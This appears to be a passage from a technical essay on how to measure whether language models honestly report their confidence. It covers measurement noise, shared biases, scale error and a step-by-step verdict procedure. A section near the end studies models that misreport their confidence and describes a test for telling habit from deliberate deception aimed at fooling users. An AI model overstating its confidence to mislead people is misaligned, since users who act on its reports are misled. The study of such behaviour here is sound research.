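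Different measures of credence can disagree about whether a model overstates or understates its credence. For Mistral 7B on competition mathematics, Miao and Ungar found an ECE of 0.35 for stated confidence and 0.74 for the token probability of the answer. If stated confidence and token probability were both too high throughout, stated confidence was about 38 points lower on average. Judged by token probability, the model understated its credence, which brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Miao and Ungar instead diagnose a readout failure, based on a probe fitted to accuracy. Token probability may be no better a guide to credence here if the model's working had already determined the answer.

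### How noise makes a faithful model look unfaithful

So far the measured credence has been exact. Suppose instead that the researcher observes m = c + e, where e is a random error that averages zero, has variance v and is unrelated to s, c and y. Putting m in place of c gives:

E(s − m)² = E(s − c)² + v

E(m − y)² = E(c − y)² + v

2E[(s − m)(m − y)] = 2E[(s − c)(c − y)] − 2v

Both errors grow by v and the cross term falls by 2v, so the total stays the same and gives no warning. Take a model that has a credence of 70% in each answer, states 70% and is right 70% of the time. The researcher estimates its credence from ten samples, which gives a sampling variance of 0.021:

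| Term | True value | Value from ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reporting error | 0 | 0.021 |
| Squared credence error | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| Cross term | 0 | −0.042 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The square root of 0.021 is about 0.14, so a perfectly faithful model appears to typically misreport by about 14 points. Because the cross term is negative, these misreports might also seem to improve the model's accuracy.

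Noise of this kind does not bias the plain average of s − m, which has a standard error of about 1 point over 200 such answers. A researcher can therefore show that a model overclaims on average with far fewer samples per question than are needed to show that a single statement overclaims.

Stated confidence is also noisy, because it varies with the wording of the question. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in their answers to 100 trivia questions, then asked again in equivalent words. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average and crossed an 80% cut-off for 4% to 9% of the answers. A 5-point reporting error on one answer is therefore no larger than the change that rewording alone produces.

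Noise in a score distorts results more when a researcher uses that score to select answers. Psychologists have encountered this problem in studies of people. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, start from a contradiction between two literatures. People look underconfident when researchers sort their judgments by objective probability, and overconfident when they sort them by stated probability. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe the model behind Erev and colleagues' explanation, in which a stated probability rises with a person's covert confidence but also contains random error.

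Suppose a language model has credences of 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, all calibrated. Half the time it states its credence exactly. Otherwise it states 20 points too much or 20 points too little, with equal chance. The answers behind each statement then look like this:

| Stated confidence | Average credence, and share right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 47% |
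| 20% | 40% |

A researcher who examines only the statements of 100% will find that the model overclaims by 20 points, although it has no tendency to overclaim. If the credence measure is noisy, selecting answers with a high measured credence instead makes honest statements look too low, because many of those measurements are too high by chance.

Harvey (1997) objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who first tried to explain it did. The objection is useful here because symmetrical noise makes high stated confidence too high and low stated confidence too low without changing the average. It therefore cannot explain a model that overclaims by 20 points across all its answers. Near 0% or 100%, however, the noise can't be symmetrical, because stated confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%.

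### What more measurement can recover

A second measurement of the same credence removes the effect of noise on the squared terms. Let m₁ = c + e₁ and m₂ = c + e₂, with errors that are independent of each other and of everything else. Then:

E[(s − m₁)(s − m₂)] = E(s − c)²

The variance v drops out because the product contains no squared error. The researcher can divide the ten samples into two sets of five, calculate a frequency from each, and average the product over many answers. The result is close to zero for the faithful model above and close to 0.04 for a model that overstates every credence by 20 points. The same method works for the credence error, with y in place of s. If the researcher also collects each statement twice and pairs s₁ with m₁ and s₂ with m₂, the noise in the statements drops out too, leaving the systematic misreport.

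Averaging many of a model's confidence statements does not measure its credence. Ariely and colleagues point out that the average of one judge's repeated estimates settles on what that judge tends to state, which may be no better calibrated. If a model habitually states 90% when its credence is 70%, a thousand statements will average 90%. Averaging across judges with different information does make an estimate more informative about the truth, and Ariely and colleagues found a substantial improvement with only two to six judges. Pooling several language models would likewise improve predictions, but it would not reveal the credence of any one of them.

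Repeating a measurement also does nothing about a bias that every repetition shares. Suppose a model states 90% and two different measures both give 70%. At least three accounts fit:

| Model's credence | Bias of both measures | Reporting error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 20 points |
| 80% | 10 points too low | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 points too low | none |

All three lines of the table predict the same statements and the same measurements, so these data do not identify the credence. Collecting more samples only makes the researcher surer of the 70%. Knowing the correct answers doesn't help either, because if 60% of the model's answers are right, all three lines are still possible. The researcher could infer credence from accuracy only by assuming that the model's credences are calibrated.

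Shared biases are a realistic worry. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question. All three agreed with the original answer for four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other model's eight. The models may have held those misconceptions firmly, in which case the agreement correctly indicates high credence. Or they may have had a default reply that raised both token probability and answer frequency. Three samples are too few to show even that the reply was stable.

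A bias that affects both the measure and the stated confidence is worse, because it hides the misreport altogether. Kumaran found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. One credence may drive both. But if the direction represents a readiness to commit to an answer, and training has made the model too ready, it will state too much confidence and abstain too rarely, so its statements and choices will agree even though both overstate its credence.

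Questions about chance can help break the tie, because they show how far off a measure is when the credence is known. It is an assumption that the measure is equally far off on history questions, and comparing measures on those questions alone cannot test it.

### A wrong scale and lost information

Some reporting errors do more harm than others. A model that states 95% when its credence is 90%, and 85% when its credence is 50%, misleads anyone who takes it literally, but someone who knows how its stated confidence corresponds to its credence can still recover the credence. If the model states 90% in both cases, nobody can tell from the stated confidence which credence it has.

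To separate the two faults, let r be the average credence behind a given statement. Then:

E(s − c)² = E(s − r)² + E(r − c)²

The first term on the right is scale error, which disappears if one replaces each statement with r. The second is lost information, the variation in credence among answers with the same statement. There is no cross term, because r − c averages zero for each value of s. In this example, half of each model's answers have a credence of 90% and half have a credence of 50%:

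| What the model states | Scale error | Lost information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 90% for everything | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70% for everything | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The model that always states 70% has the lowest total error and the right average, but it misstates each of its credences by 20 points. The model that states 95% and 85% is the only one that a correction can make perfectly faithful.

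The formula is based on one that statisticians use for accuracy. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) divide the squared error of a confidence score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when answers with the same score have different chances of being right. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns that people often mistake a calibrated score for the true probability in each case, when it is only an average over cases. It gives an example of a calibrated classifier whose scores differ from the true probability in every case.

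Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for people's birth dates and scored its confidence by how consistent its answers were. The scores were close to calibrated overall, and satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The researchers improved the scores by correcting each group separately. This helps users, but the correction relies on the researchers' knowledge of the groups and the right answers, so it doesn't show that the model's statements contained the added information.

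For the same reason, a correction for scale error must be one fixed, increasing function, fitted to the credence measure on some topics and tested on others. Refitting it for each dataset can make two nearly unrelated scores agree, as happened in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a model whose stated confidence left out information available inside the model. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL answered questions about images degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one where its accuracy was 0.22. An internal confidence score for the same predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. Lowering every stated confidence by a fixed amount would bring the average closer to the model's accuracy, but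 would not show a user which answers to doubt.

Most models probably fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that sometimes preserves the order of a model's internal scores. In a small test, they drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and chose the final answer by vote. Unweighted voting was right 73% of the time. Weighting the votes by three levels of stated confidence raised this to 75%, and weighting them by a rating from 0 to 10 raised it to 78%. The finer scale seems to have carried more information, although asking for a rating may also have changed the answers.

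### Misreporting without deception

A reporting error is the difference between a model's stated confidence and its credence, whatever the cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical account of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. A model that learned in training to sound certain could overstate every credence by 20 points without aiming to influence the listener's beliefs, and on this account it would not be deceiving anyone.

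*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape alone. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Between the opossum and the poker player is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests the whining is a habit.

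The same kind of test would work for a model that overstates its confidence. A researcher could ask the same question each time but tell the model that the user already knows the answer, will check it, or will act on it at once. If the model overstates its confidence by 20 points in every case, the overstatement looks like a habit. If it does so only when the user could be fooled and fooling the user would serve a goal the model has been given, that is better evidence of deception.

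Even that evidence would need careful interpretation, because Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it is willing to say. If a prompt raises both the credence and the stated confidence, the higher stated confidence is honest, so the researcher has to measure the credence again under each prompt. The model may also only be playing a role that the prompt gave it. Smith and colleagues think that a model's beliefs and goals may in the worst case be underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles what they are. Developers can still reduce overclaiming by measuring it and training against it, whatever its cause.

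### Reaching a verdict

A researcher who wants to judge whether a model's stated confidence is honest could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the proposition, the prompt and the point in the conversation, and use them for every measurement. If the model answers in words, convert them to numbers before looking at the correct answers. Ghosh and colleagues at first gave each label the share of right answers that carried it, then switched to a fixed conversion because the first one was circular.
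2. Collect each statement at least twice, in different words, and count the replies that contain no usable figure. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave Karmakar and Chatterjee almost no readable confidence on three of five datasets. They left out any combination where fewer than 80% of replies were readable.
3. Take at least two credence measures of different kinds, each of them twice. If one uses bets, include odds whose thresholds lie on both sides of the stated confidence.
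4. Try every measure on questions about chance and on paraphrases, and check that bets respond to the odds. Drop the measures that fail, and note how far the others are off.
5. Calculate the average reporting error by each remaining measure, then the squared error from paired measurements. Choose answers by topic, never because their stated confidence or measured credence is high.
6. Fit one correction for scale on some topics and test it on others, to find out how much information the statements have lost.
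7. Bring in the correct answers last, to calculate the credence error.

The results then fall into a few cases:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every remaining measure is below the statement by more than its noise and likely bias | The model overclaims, by a range that covers all the measures |
| Every gap is within noise and likely bias | No misreporting found, above the size that the test could detect |
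| Some measures are clearly above the statement and others clearly below | Withhold judgment |
| Some gaps are clear and others are not | Report the range, but withhold judgment on whether the model misreports |
| No measure passes the questions about chance, or many statements are missing | Withhold judgment |

In the case with three measures, the gaps were 5, 20 and 30 points. Suppose results on the questions about chance suggest that each measure could be off by up to 10 points. The reporting error then lies anywhere from an understatement of 5 points to an overstatement of 40, and the researcher should withhold judgment. If token probability fails the questions about chance and is dropped, the range narrows to an overstatement of 10 to 40 points, and the researcher can conclude that the model states more confidence than it has. Since the total error in stated confidence is 30 points,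 the credence error lies between 20 points too high and 10 points too low, so the researcher still can't say whether the model's credences are too high.
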